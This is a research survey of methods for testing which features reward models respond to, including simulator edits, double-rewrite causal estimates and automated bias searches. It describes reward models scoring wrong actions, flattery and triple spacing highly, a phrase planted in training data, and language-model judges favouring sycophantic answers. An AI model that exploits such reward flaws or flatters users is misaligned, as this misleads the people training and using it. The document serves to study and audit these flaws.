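Neither paper applied its generator to a learned reward. Doing so would require replacing the desired action with a desired reward value. For an Atari reward that outputs about 0 or about 1, one could sort the frames into two groups by output and use the method of Huber and colleagues almost unchanged. A reward with a continuous range would need a target value, as in the formula of Wachter and colleagues.

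The generator would also have to generate several frames at once. Huber and colleagues generate one frame and repeat it four times before giving it to the policy. This repetition removes all motion. It would also remove any change in the score display, and the Seaquest reward may have relied on such changes.

The hardest problem is that a generator learns from recordings which things occur together. If it were used to raise the reward in the brake-light example, it would probably change both the pedal and the light, so the result would not show which one the reward responds to. Generated frames are therefore better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. Testing whether the reward responds to the light requires changing only the light, even if the result looks unnatural.

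A similar search exists for reward models that score images. These models rate how good a picture is, usually for a given prompt, and developers use them to train and filter image generators. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues started from generated pictures of people from different demographic groups, with prompts that mentioned only an occupation, such as "A photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the generator's random input noise step by step to raise the reward. With the reward model HPS, a classifier labelled the person in the final picture White in 89.2% of the cases that began with a non-White person. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP.

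This search shows the direction in which a reward model pushes a picture, but it doesn't look for the smallest change and can also alter pose and clothing. The classifier was built on CLIP, and HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so the measurement was not fully independent of HPS.

### Edited images scored by a reward model

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of matched images that differ mainly in a person's apparent race or gender. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was a negative word such as "dishonest". For occupations, the score gap between women and men tended to follow women's share of US employment in each occupation. Gender and race had less effect in a dataset that showed uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because those images contained other evidence of the occupation.

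The researchers point out that these are not strict counterfactuals, because the images in a set may also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. Averaging over many sets removes random differences, but not those that regularly accompany gender, as facial hair does. The scores clearly depend on something that varies with apparent race and gender, but the sets cannot separate the effect of skin colour or facial features from that of other correlated differences.

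A simulator allows a much cleaner edit. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Robometer in *CRITICHACK*. Robometer is a reward model that estimates the probability of success from the instruction and eight frames of a robot's attempt. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but the robot sometimes opened the upper drawer. Robometer's average score for these failures was 0.61, almost as high as the 0.64 for successes.

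To find out where that score came from, the researchers restored the saved simulator state for each frame, returned every object not named in the instruction to its initial position, and rendered the frames again. The robot, the middle drawer and the instruction stayed the same. The average score of the wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. In a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube but sometimes stacked a similar one, the same edit lowered the score of the wrong stacks from 0.67 to 0.01 and left the score of the correct stacks at 0.55. The failures were still failures after the edit, so a correct reward would not have changed, but Robometer had been rewarding movement of the wrong object.

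Luo and colleagues also kept the frames fixed and changed the instruction, which tests how the reward model uses the instruction rather than how it responds to the scene. When the instruction named the upper drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than attempts that had opened the upper one (0.60).

Resetting the unnamed objects takes no labels or generative model, and the same program works for every attempt. Like the trajectory search of Wehner and colleagues, this method requires a simulator that can return to a saved state. With video from a real robot, someone would have to edit the images directly, and off-target changes would again be hard to avoid.

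## Rewriting text so that one property changes

To test Robometer, Luo and colleagues returned the wrong drawer to its starting position and left the rest of the scene unchanged. Changing only one property is rarely possible with text. For example, the words added to lengthen an answer may also supply a fact, repeat one or change the tone, and a reward model could respond to any of these.

A short program can make some edits, such as deleting bold type. But sentiment, complexity and helpfulness depend on meaning, so researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the text. Language models tend to change more than they were asked to. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to shorten film reviews and change nothing else, but it also removed stray HTML tags. Their method corrects for such off-target changes by having the language model rewrite every text twice.

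### Comparing group averages

The simplest way to find out whether a reward model favours an attribute requires no rewriting. A researcher labels each answer W = 1 if it has the attribute and W = 0 if it lacks it, then compares the average scores:

naive estimate = mean R(x, y) where W = 1, minus mean R(x, y) where W = 0.

Comparing a reward model's scores for answers with and without an attribute can mislead, because the two groups usually differ in other ways too. If the helpful answers in a dataset are also longer, a reward model that only measures length will score them higher, and it will appear to reward helpfulness. More data with the same correlation would not help.

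Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a related result for panels of judge models. In their simplified setting, answer quality and a surface property each shift the judges' scores in a different direction. Ordinary scores are not enough to tell which direction is quality, however many are collected. Researchers can identify it by comparing pairs of texts that differ only in the surface property, because quality cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

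The quantity that Reber and colleagues want is the average treatment effect, or ATE:

ATE = E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))].

Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute, and are otherwise identical. The dataset contains only one of them. Averaging the difference in reward between the two versions over answers that already have the attribute gives the effect on the treated (ATT), and averaging it over answers that lack the attribute gives the effect on the untreated (ATU). These effects can differ because removing the attribute may change the reward by a different amount than adding it does. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of the ATT and ATU, weighted by the size of each group.

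### One rewrite

Let Re(y, w) be the language model's rewrite of y with the attribute set to w. The single-rewrite estimator uses this rewrite in place of the missing version:

- If y has the attribute, the estimated effect is R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)).
- If y lacks it, the estimated effect is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y).

In an example from Reber and colleagues, a film review has the attribute they are testing and also contains typos. The reward model scores it at −7.6. GPT-4o removes the attribute but also corrects the typos, and the new version scores −5.6. The estimated effect of the attribute is therefore −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which suggests that the attribute lowers the score, but the typos may account for the whole difference.

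The direction of this error depends on whether the original answer has the attribute. If rewriting makes a text tidier and the reward model scores tidy text higher, the estimated effect will be too low for answers that have the attribute and too high for answers that lack it. In the average treatment effect (ATE), the two errors would cancel if the groups were equally large and equally untidy, but there is no general reason to expect that.

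### Two rewrites

The remedy is to ask the language model to put the attribute back and to compare the two rewrites with each other:

- If y has the attribute, the estimated effect is R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).
- If y lacks it, the estimated effect is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

In the film review example, the rewrite of the rewrite has the attribute again but still has no typos. It scores −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so the estimated effect is 0.

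The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Label every answer as having or lacking the attribute, using existing labels or a classifier.
2. Have the language model switch the attribute.
3. Have it switch the attribute back in the text it has just written.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences within each group to get the ATT and the ATU, and weight them by group size to get the ATE.

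The original answer's score never enters the calculation. The original only supplies a label and a starting text.

Reber and colleagues print scores from the reward model ArmoRM for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations. The attribute is length. Four of the answers count as short and four as long, and their average scores show how the two estimators come apart:

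| | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short originals | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Long originals | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| All eight | | | | 0.019 | 0.002 |

Lengthening the short answers raised their scores by 0.029, but shortening them again lowered the scores by only 0.004, so most of the gain came from something other than length. One original began "Pros for ssd's: -Smaller form factors available", and GPT-4o rewrote it as a properly punctuated list, which stayed tidy when shortened again. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect of length on ArmoRM, but Reber and colleagues found on the full ELI5 data that single and double rewrites gave very different values for the average treatment effect, whether over all answers (ATE), the treated ones (ATT) or the untreated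 ones (ATU).

### Two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer on average, under two assumptions. They divide an answer into the target attribute W, the properties Z that the rewriter leaves alone, such as topic and language, and the properties ξ that it may change, such as punctuation and word choice. They then assume:

- **Side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite.** Every rewrite draws a new ξ at random from the same distribution, whether the instruction was to add the attribute or to remove it.
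- **Side effects add to the reward without interacting with anything else.** The reward is a sum, R = A(x, W, Z) + B(x, ξ). The attribute may interact with the topic, but neither may interact with the punctuation.

For an answer that has the attribute, the expected double-rewrite difference is then

[A(x, 1, Z) + E B] − [A(x, 0, Z) + E B] = A(x, 1, Z) − A(x, 0, Z),

where E B is the average contribution of the rewriter's own style. It appears on both sides and cancels. With a single rewrite, one side contains the original's style instead, and the difference between the two styles remains in the estimate. If the rewards are bounded and the answers are independent samples, the error of the double-rewrite estimator shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers.

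Some of the paper's samples seem to break the assumption about direction. One answer listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do for a student. When told to make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o wrote "is unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When told to make it positive again, GPT-4o wrote that the degree "prepares you", and the score rose to 0.109. Both estimators give a drop of about 0.07 for negative sentiment, but the edit also reversed a factual claim. The double rewrite cannot remove this side effect, because the claim is reversed in one version and restored in the other.

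A side effect of the first rewrite can also be impossible to undo. A user asked for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original answer listed five. The unhelpful rewrite was "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When GPT-4o rewrote this sentence to be helpful again, it added a friendly opening but no songs, because it did not see the user's question. The original scored 0.102, the unhelpful rewrite 0.059 and the second rewrite 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043 if the unhelpful rewrite is compared with the original, but 0.009 if it is compared with the second rewrite.

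The same pattern appears in the paper's random sample of helpfulness rewrites. Seven of the eight originals were helpful, and for those seven the single-rewrite effect averages 0.038, while the double-rewrite effect averages about 0. Reber and colleagues expect helpfulness to increase this model's reward, so the single rewrite is probably closer to the truth for these answers. The double rewrite works best for attributes that a rewriter can restore from the text alone.

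The assumption that side effects add up could also fail in ordinary ways. Suppose tidy formatting adds 0.5 to the score of a long answer and nothing to the score of a short one, and lengthening an untidy answer adds 0.2. Both rewrites are tidy, so the double rewrite gives an effect of 0.7, which is correct for tidy answers but 0.5 too high for the untidy originals. The 0.7 may still be more useful than the 0.2 for a reward model that will mostly score text written by language models.

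### Tests with known answers

Reber and colleagues compared the estimators on datasets they built so that they had good reason to expect a particular result. In one, the attribute was whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. The reviews that began with a vowel also had typos. Rewriting corrected typos in only one of the two groups, so the errors of the single rewrite could not cancel in the ATE. The naive comparison is also flawed here, because it compares reviews with typos to reviews without them.

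The paper includes ArmoRM scores for four of the reviews with typos. Across these, the single rewrite gives an average effect of −0.018 for the initial vowel, and the double rewrite gives 0.0001. In one review, GPT-4o corrected only the opening sentence and left words such as "ealry" and "htis" in the rest. The second rewrite left the same words misspelled, so their effects on the score still cancelled. The rewriter's side effects can differ between texts, as long as they are about the same in the two rewrites of each text.

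Another test used DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, as the reward model, with its positive-sentiment score as the reward. It classifies film reviews accurately, so the researchers assumed that length has almost no effect on it. They then made 11 datasets in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. The first had 2,287 reviews of each kind: long positive, short positive, long negative and short negative. The last had 4,574 long positive reviews, 4,574 short negative ones and nothing else. The naive estimate of length's effect became large, because comparing long with short reviews increasingly meant comparing positive with negative ones. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

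They did the same with ArmoRM and HelpSteer, a set of answers that people had rated for helpfulness and complexity. The true effect of helpfulness is unknown here, but it should not depend on how often helpful answers in the dataset are also complex. The naive estimate rose as the two attributes became more correlated, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate changed least.

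An estimate that stays constant as the mix of texts changes is only limited evidence that the estimate is unbiased. Both rewriting methods compare versions of the same text and average the results, so changing the mix has little effect on them even if every comparison is biased. The DistilBERT and HelpSteer tests are good evidence against the naive comparison, but the reviews with typos are a better test of whether a second rewrite is worth making.

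### Length bias in real reward models

Reber and colleagues applied the method to three open reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. One, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, had a reputation for favouring long answers. The naive comparison showed a considerably larger length effect than the double rewrite, which means that much of the apparent bias came from other differences between the long and short answers in the data. For instance, long answers may often be more helpful, and a good reward model should score helpful answers higher.

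FsfairX still had some length bias. OffsetBias was designed to correct several of FsfairX's biases, including this one. According to the double-rewrite estimates, it removed the remaining length effect but also began to penalise complexity. The third model, ArmoRM, had little length bias and no complexity penalty. A developer who relied on the naive estimate could overcorrect for length and produce a reward model that penalises good long answers.

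These results apply to length as GPT-4o adds and removes it. The instruction was only to make the answer longer or shorter and change nothing else, and a different instruction would change the length in a different way. With an instruction to add supporting detail, for example, the estimate would include the value of that detail. Reber and colleagues accept that some of this ambiguity is unavoidable and see an advantage in stating the intended change in ordinary language.

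### Cancelling side effects in other ways

The double rewrite is one of several ways to make side effects cancel. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses a placebo edit. It studies systems that look up documents, rewrite them and pass the result to a language model that answers a question. To measure how much the answer's presence in the rewritten text matters, the researchers replace the answer with a mask and record the drop in accuracy. They then mask a different passage and subtract the resulting drop. Both edits insert the same mask, so its disruptive effect cancels. For a reward model, one could compare deleting an apology with deleting another phrase of the same length. This works for removing words but is harder to apply to a property like tone, which runs through the whole text.

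He et al. take two different answers to the same prompt, add a behaviour to the lower-scoring one and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The behaviour passes as an explanation of the scores only if the first score rises and the second falls. A general bonus for rewritten text would make the first half of the test easier to pass and the second half harder. When Qwen3-4B, which they had trained for the task, proposed behaviours to explain FsfairX's scores, 65% passed the first half, 59% passed the second and 48% passed both. The test checks only the direction of each change, so it does not give an effect size corrected for such a bonus.

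Statistical adjustment is another option. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes a method that generates texts with varying amounts of a feature, measures how much of the feature each text contains, and uses machine learning to adjust for the other changes. But a complete description of a text also describes the target feature, so adjusting for everything in it would leave no difference to study.

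### Using several rewriters

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define an attribute's effect using two rewrites of an answer, one that adds the attribute and one that removes it. But to save money, they used the original answer as the version without the attribute. Their estimate therefore relies on a single rewrite and includes any general effect of being rewritten.

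They tried to limit that effect through the instructions and the choice of rewriters. To prevent the kind of correction that caused trouble in the film review, they instructed the rewriter to leave mistakes and possible improvements alone unless the edit required changing them. For the final tests they used three rewriters from different companies: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. If an effect appears with all three, it is unlikely to come from one model's tendencies, though it could still come from tendencies that all three share.

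The rewriters agreed only moderately on individual answers. Across 4,320 cases, the reward differences from any two rewriters had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.53. A single rewritten answer is therefore weak evidence about an attribute, and averages over many answers are more reliable.

Using the original as the version without the attribute also assumes that the original lacks it. Wang and colleagues checked this for 17 attributes. Most were rare before rewriting and present in over 90% of answers afterwards. The worst case was long bullet points, which 29.7% of the originals already had and only 77.3% of the rewrites had. The edit therefore raised the attribute's frequency by about 48 percentage points instead of 100, so the average reward difference probably understates the effect by about half.

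They also showed a language model pairs of originals and rewrites and asked it to guess what each edit was meant to change. Its guess was essentially right in the vast majority of cases. This check can catch an edit whose side effects are more noticeable than its intended effect, but it could easily miss a subtle side effect.

### Rejecting bad rewrites

Liu and colleagues use a program that applies fixed rules, such as removing headings or deleting repeated sentences, instead of rewriting text freely. The program then rejects edits that change too much. At least 55% of the tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, must overlap with the original. The threshold is 75% for code and 85% for mathematics, where a small change can make an answer wrong. Edits to code and mathematics must also keep every number. The program discards empty and unchanged results.

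These checks take little compute and are consistent, but they do not measure meaning. Changing "able" to "unable" in a long answer could reverse a claim while keeping nearly all the tokens and every number. The rules also cover only surface properties. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may occasionally remove useful information or fail to remove the intended cue.

If no edit of an answer passes, their program sets that answer's sensitivity to zero. This suits their purpose of giving less weight to suspicious training examples, because it avoids penalising an example without evidence. In an audit, the same rule would treat a failed test as a finding that the reward model is insensitive. Such cases should be left out of the average, as should rewrites that change nothing. In one of Reber and colleagues' helpfulness samples, the original and both rewrites received exactly the same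 score, and the visible parts of the three texts are identical. GPT-4o had apparently left the answer unchanged, perhaps because models with safety training often avoid making an answer less helpful.

Shin and Sala use fixed rules for some edits and a language model for others, and keep only the pairs that pass automatic checks. When they ask the model for a more concise answer, for example, they tell it to preserve the claims, sentiment and numbers. They deliberately don't subtract the average change in score, because a consistent rise or fall may itself be a bias, so a constant bonus for being rewritten would also remain.

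### Grading rewrites

A language model can also grade the rewrites, and can detect changes in meaning that a word count would miss. He et al. had two models grade edits to 50 pairs of answers on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means a minimal edit that makes the intended change. They compared a direct request to add or remove a behaviour with their own procedure, in which a language model first checks that the behaviour distinguishes the two answers and quotes the passages that show it, and the rewriter then edits around those passages. They used random edits as a control.

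| Kind of edit | GPT-5-mini, adding | GPT-5-mini, removing | GPT-4.1-mini, adding | GPT-4.1-mini, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 9.38 | 7.97 | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Guided by quoted passages | 9.60 | 9.32 | 9.49 | 9.19 |
| Random edit | 3.17 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 4.21 |

The quoted passages helped mainly with removal, where the rewriter has to find every place that shows the behaviour. GPT-5-mini also wrote the edits, so its grades are not independent. GPT-4.1-mini gave similar grades, but it comes from the same company and may overlook the same things.

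High average grades do not rule out important side effects in particular cases. In one example from He and colleagues, a user asks why waves are always on land, and the edit is supposed to add a question about which type of wave the user means. The rewriter added this question but also removed an irrelevant one about waves on the moon. The score rose from −4.156 to −1.688, and removing the irrelevant question may account for some of the rise.

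Human checks are slower, but they help estimate how many errors automatic graders miss. In *UNMASK* (2026), which tests text classifiers, a graduate-level reviewer examined 100 rewrites that a language model had already accepted. The unwanted feature was gone from 98, but only 94 still had the correct label. The label was still correct for 49 of 50 online comments and 45 of 50 items about whether one sentence follows from another, where a slight change in wording can alter the answer.

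An error rate of 6% matters little when the attribute's effect is large, but it can make an attribute with no effect appear to have a small one. If each accidental change of meaning lowers the reward by 2, the average reward difference will be −0.12 even when the attribute has no effect. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, so sample size is seldom a limitation. But a larger sample would not correct this error, and with that many reviews even a difference this small could be statistically significant.

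Reading a sample of the rewrites can reveal errors. Reber and colleagues did this and found that GPT-4o often answered questions it was supposed to rewrite, so they added an instruction against this. They also found that when GPT-4o had to give a negative sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes to "the same size", it changed the phrase to "annoyingly the same size". No instruction could fix that because the original had no clear sentiment to reverse, so they used only datasets in which the attribute was consistently well defined.

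## What text edits have shown reward models respond to

Most studies that edit text to test reward models choose a feature in advance, add it to a set of answers and record how the scores change. This method suits faults that people already suspect, such as a preference for long answers. Newer programs also search for features that nobody listed beforehand.

### Five features chosen in advance

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five common habits of language models: length, structure (presenting an answer as a list), jargon, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). An edit that adds vagueness might replace the claim that exercise reduces visceral fat and lowers diabetes risk with the claim that it helps with weight and supports health.

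They used the double rewrite to make 100 pairs of answers for each feature, so both answers in a pair came from the rewriter. They matched the questions to the feature. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions were about scientific research, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw. Three people compared the answers in each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, then scored the pairs.

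The reward models scored the altered answer higher in more than 60% of pairs, and their preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4%. Both rates are needed to interpret the results. The models scored answers with lists higher 89.5% of the time, but the conflict rate for structure was only about 15% because people usually preferred the lists too. For sycophancy, the models favored the altered answer about as often as people did but conflicted with them in 40.6% of pairs, so they evidently favored it in different cases. For jargon and vagueness, the conflict rate was above 50%, which is worse than chance.

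Two details probably affect these figures. People could rate a pair as a tie, and the formula for the conflict rate counts a tie as a vote against the altered answer. A reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, so a tie counts as a conflict whenever the model scores the altered answer even slightly higher. The edits also changed more than the intended attribute. In the sample edit for length, a sentence about the benefits of exercise gained a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. Shortening the answer again would probably remove those facts, so the double rewrite would not cancel their effect. The 60.1% preference for longer answers may therefore include some preference for extra information.

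Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to three general language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked which answer was better. The models chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

### From the training data to the reward model

These preferences may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two answers used a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The reward models may therefore have amplified a weak tendency in the data.

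In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that a reward model can learn to rely on a phrase that happens to be common in preferred answers. They trained reward models on data in which they had added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of both kinds, so it no longer indicated which answer was better. A standard reward model ranked 59.2% of these test pairs correctly, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested on the original data. But the planted link was much stronger than the natural ones. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one about 94% of the time.

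A model may not use every correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* tested this on text classifiers. Its program found ten patterns that predicted the label in a training set, such as negation words, then edited them out of the inputs to see whether the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. The program also found patterns in RewardBench 2, a preference dataset for testing reward models, but the researchers did not test whether editing them changed a reward model's scores. Those patterns are correlated with preferred answers in the data, but a reward model may not respond to them.

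### Tests with known right answers

Questions with a known answer make it easier to tell whether a preference is a mistake, because nobody has to judge the quality of the text. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, mostly used such questions to test five reward models. Three were recent Skywork models, one was a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the last was an older and weaker model built on DeBERTa. Four of their five tests used edits:

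| Bias | What they changed or compared | True edit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | made a correct maths solution longer and ranked it against a wrong one | yes | the older model favoured the longer version; several newer ones penalised it |
| Overconfidence | added an expression of doubt to an answer | yes | all five penalised doubt, even in wrong answers |
| Sycophancy | added a suggested answer to the user's message | yes, to the prompt | all five sometimes followed wrong suggestions |
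| Answer position | moved the correct option to a different place in the list | yes | results varied by 2% to 28% across positions |
| Model-specific style | compared existing answers without changing them | no | weak correlations with reward |

The overconfidence test is the cleanest because a fixed template makes the change, so no rewriter can also correct a typo or add a fact. One version of each answer begins "The answer is", and the other begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Fein and colleagues wanted a correct answer to score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. All five reward models usually scored a confident wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. Adding the hedge to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy at picking them by 22.6% on average.

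Another edit added a label for low, medium or high confidence to each answer. A good reward model should favour "high" on questions it can answer correctly and "low" on the others. The correlation between the favoured label and correctness was at most 0.35, and zero for the DeBERTa model.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers used only questions on which a reward model had scored the correct option highest before they added the user's suggestion. They compared different answers to the same edited prompt, so the comparisons were unaffected by any constant the reward model may add to all the scores for a particular prompt.

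| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The last column should be 100%, since every model had already picked the correct answer without a suggestion from the user. The DeBERTa model picked it only 60% of the time once the user had suggested it, which sycophancy cannot explain. The extra sentence seems to have disrupted its scoring in general, which may also account for some of its agreement with wrong suggestions. Sycophancy explains the AllenAI-Llama-8B results much better, because that model almost never abandoned a correct answer the user had suggested but followed wrong suggestions more than half the time.

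The style test asked whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. For each of ten language models m, the researchers computed

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other nine models,

where s_m is the log-probability that model m assigns to an answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A high value means that the answer is more typical of model m than of the others. Over 4,800 existing answers, the correlation between Δs_m and the reward had an average strength of 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model, and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. But an answer typical of a strong language model may also be a better answer. Without an edit that changes the style and keeps the content, these correlations can't show that a reward model responds to style.

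### Why the findings on length disagree

Length is the most studied feature, and the results seem to contradict each other:

| Study | Method | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | double rewrite, average change in score | open-ended text | some length bias in FsfairX, little in ArmoRM |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | double rewrite, share of pairs in which the longer answer wins | everyday questions | longer answer wins 60.1% of the time |
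| Fein and colleagues | correct solutions made longer, then ranked against wrong ones | school maths | older model favours length; several newer ones penalise it |
| Yang and colleagues | existing solutions sorted by length | maths | longer solutions score lower |

Part of the disagreement comes from the method. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length without editing any answers. They grouped the preferred solutions in their test data by length and averaged the reward within each group. The average was clearly lower for long solutions with a standard reward model and two earlier alternatives, but it hardly changed with their own CausalRM, which is designed to separate the information that should determine the reward from everything else.

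However, long solutions usually answer hard problems, and each solution in this comparison answers a different prompt. Scores for different prompts are not directly comparable, so a reward model that ignored length could still score all answers to hard problems lower, and its average scores would then fall with length. For the same reason, CausalRM's flat averages do not prove that it ignores length.

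Studies also measure the effects of these edits differently. Suppose making an answer longer always raises its score by 0.01. The average change in score would be tiny, but the longer version would always win. The maths test of Fein and colleagues records only whether the ranking changes, so it would not detect this gain unless the correct and wrong solutions had almost the same score.

The effect of length also depends on the task. The original correct maths solutions averaged 171 words and the longer versions 477. A complete solution gains nothing from another 300 words, and the small language model that added them may sometimes have introduced an error, which would justify a lower score. In answers to everyday questions, however, extra words often add information.

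Finally, the reward models differ. The developers of the newer models in the maths test chose their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this correction went too far. The penalty for complexity in OffsetBias was a similar side effect. Overcorrection may not be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on maths solutions without any such correction, and it also gave lower scores to longer ones. If length caused any of that drop, maths data may teach reward models to penalise length, perhaps because wrong solutions tend to be longer.

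A single reward model can appear to have opposite length biases. Skywork-Llama-8B tended to penalise longer maths solutions, but its scores had a correlation of +0.27 with the length of existing answers on RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of tasks. A developer therefore can't rely on a published finding about a reward model's length bias, and would need to test this by editing answers from the task the model will be used on.

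### A search for features nobody listed

Wang and colleagues wrote a program that proposes its own features. They applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, the model that Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B, which was then at the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking. The program looks for an attribute A that satisfies two conditions:

R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5.

R(A) is the average reward difference when a rewriter adds the attribute. J(A) is how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the answer with the attribute, with a tie counting as half. A bias is therefore something that raises the reward but makes the answer worse in the judge's view. The search covers one topic at a time, such as requests for medical advice, and works as follows:

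1. **Propose.** Six open language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model looks at several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and suggests features that could explain the order. The program merges similar suggestions and keeps about 64.
2. **Edit.** A rewriter adds each feature to existing answers.
3. **Score.** The reward model scores the originals and the edited answers, and the judge compares them.
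4. **Select.** The program drops the features that raise the reward least or please the judge most. It then keeps the 16 with the best combinations of high reward and low approval from the judge.
5. **Mutate.** A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the program repeats the process from the second step.
6. **Validate.** After five rounds of testing, up to ten features per topic go through a stricter test with new prompts and three different rewriters. The researchers then remove duplicates and features that people would not mind.

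In the first step, the researchers reversed the scores, so that the answers with the highest rewards appeared to have the lowest. They then asked the language model for features of the answers that appeared to score low, which encouraged it to suggest flaws. They did not mention reward model biases, because the language model might then have repeated known examples from its training data.

Testing in repeated rounds seemed to help. With the same total of 320 features per topic, five rounds found more and stronger biases than three, and three rounds found more than a single round. However, the researchers ran each version only once, and only six of the 20 topics produced any results to compare.

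### What the search found

The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, ten of them significantly raised the reward and were significantly unpopular with the judge. The table gives six of the ten, with the range over the three rewriters:

| Added feature | Topic | Reward difference | Judge prefers the edited answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| advice to see a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17% to 26% |
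| explanations of terms in brackets | the model's consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26% to 39% |
| a quotation from an official, without a source | made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| three spaces between words | politics | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| a claim to learn continuously from interactions | the model's consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| common mistakes that get people caught | unethical requests | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21% to 57% |

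The count of ten is slightly generous. A feature passed if it raised the reward with at least two rewriters and the judge disfavored it with at least two, but these did not have to be the same two. For the feature about common mistakes that get people caught, one rewriter's edits raised the reward but the judge favored them, and the judge disfavored another's edits but they barely changed the reward. Only the third rewriter's edits had both effects. The same is true of a feature that encourages conspiracy theorists to gather evidence. The other eight features showed both effects with at least two of the same rewriters.

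Whether each feature counts as a flaw depends largely on the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Triple spacing is plainly a flaw, but some people might welcome the advice about mental health, even if it seems out of place in reply to a question about whether Tupac is alive. The search can also miss a bias because of the judge. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9, but the judge showed no preference either way, so the phrase did not count as a bias. If the judge shares the preference for sycophancy that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in other language models, a search like this would miss sycophantic features too.

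The triple spacing began with one sampled answer that happened to contain a typo. The program's proposals then developed as follows:

| Round | Feature | Reward difference | Judge prefers the edited answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

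Contrary to the original guess, typing errors lowered the reward. The program presumably kept the guess because the judge rated typing errors so poorly, and two rounds later a variation of it, triple spaces, raised the reward. On the final test set, the average rise was between 1.00 and 1.27. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise of 1.2 gives the triple-spaced answer about a 77% chance of being chosen over the same answer with normal spacing.

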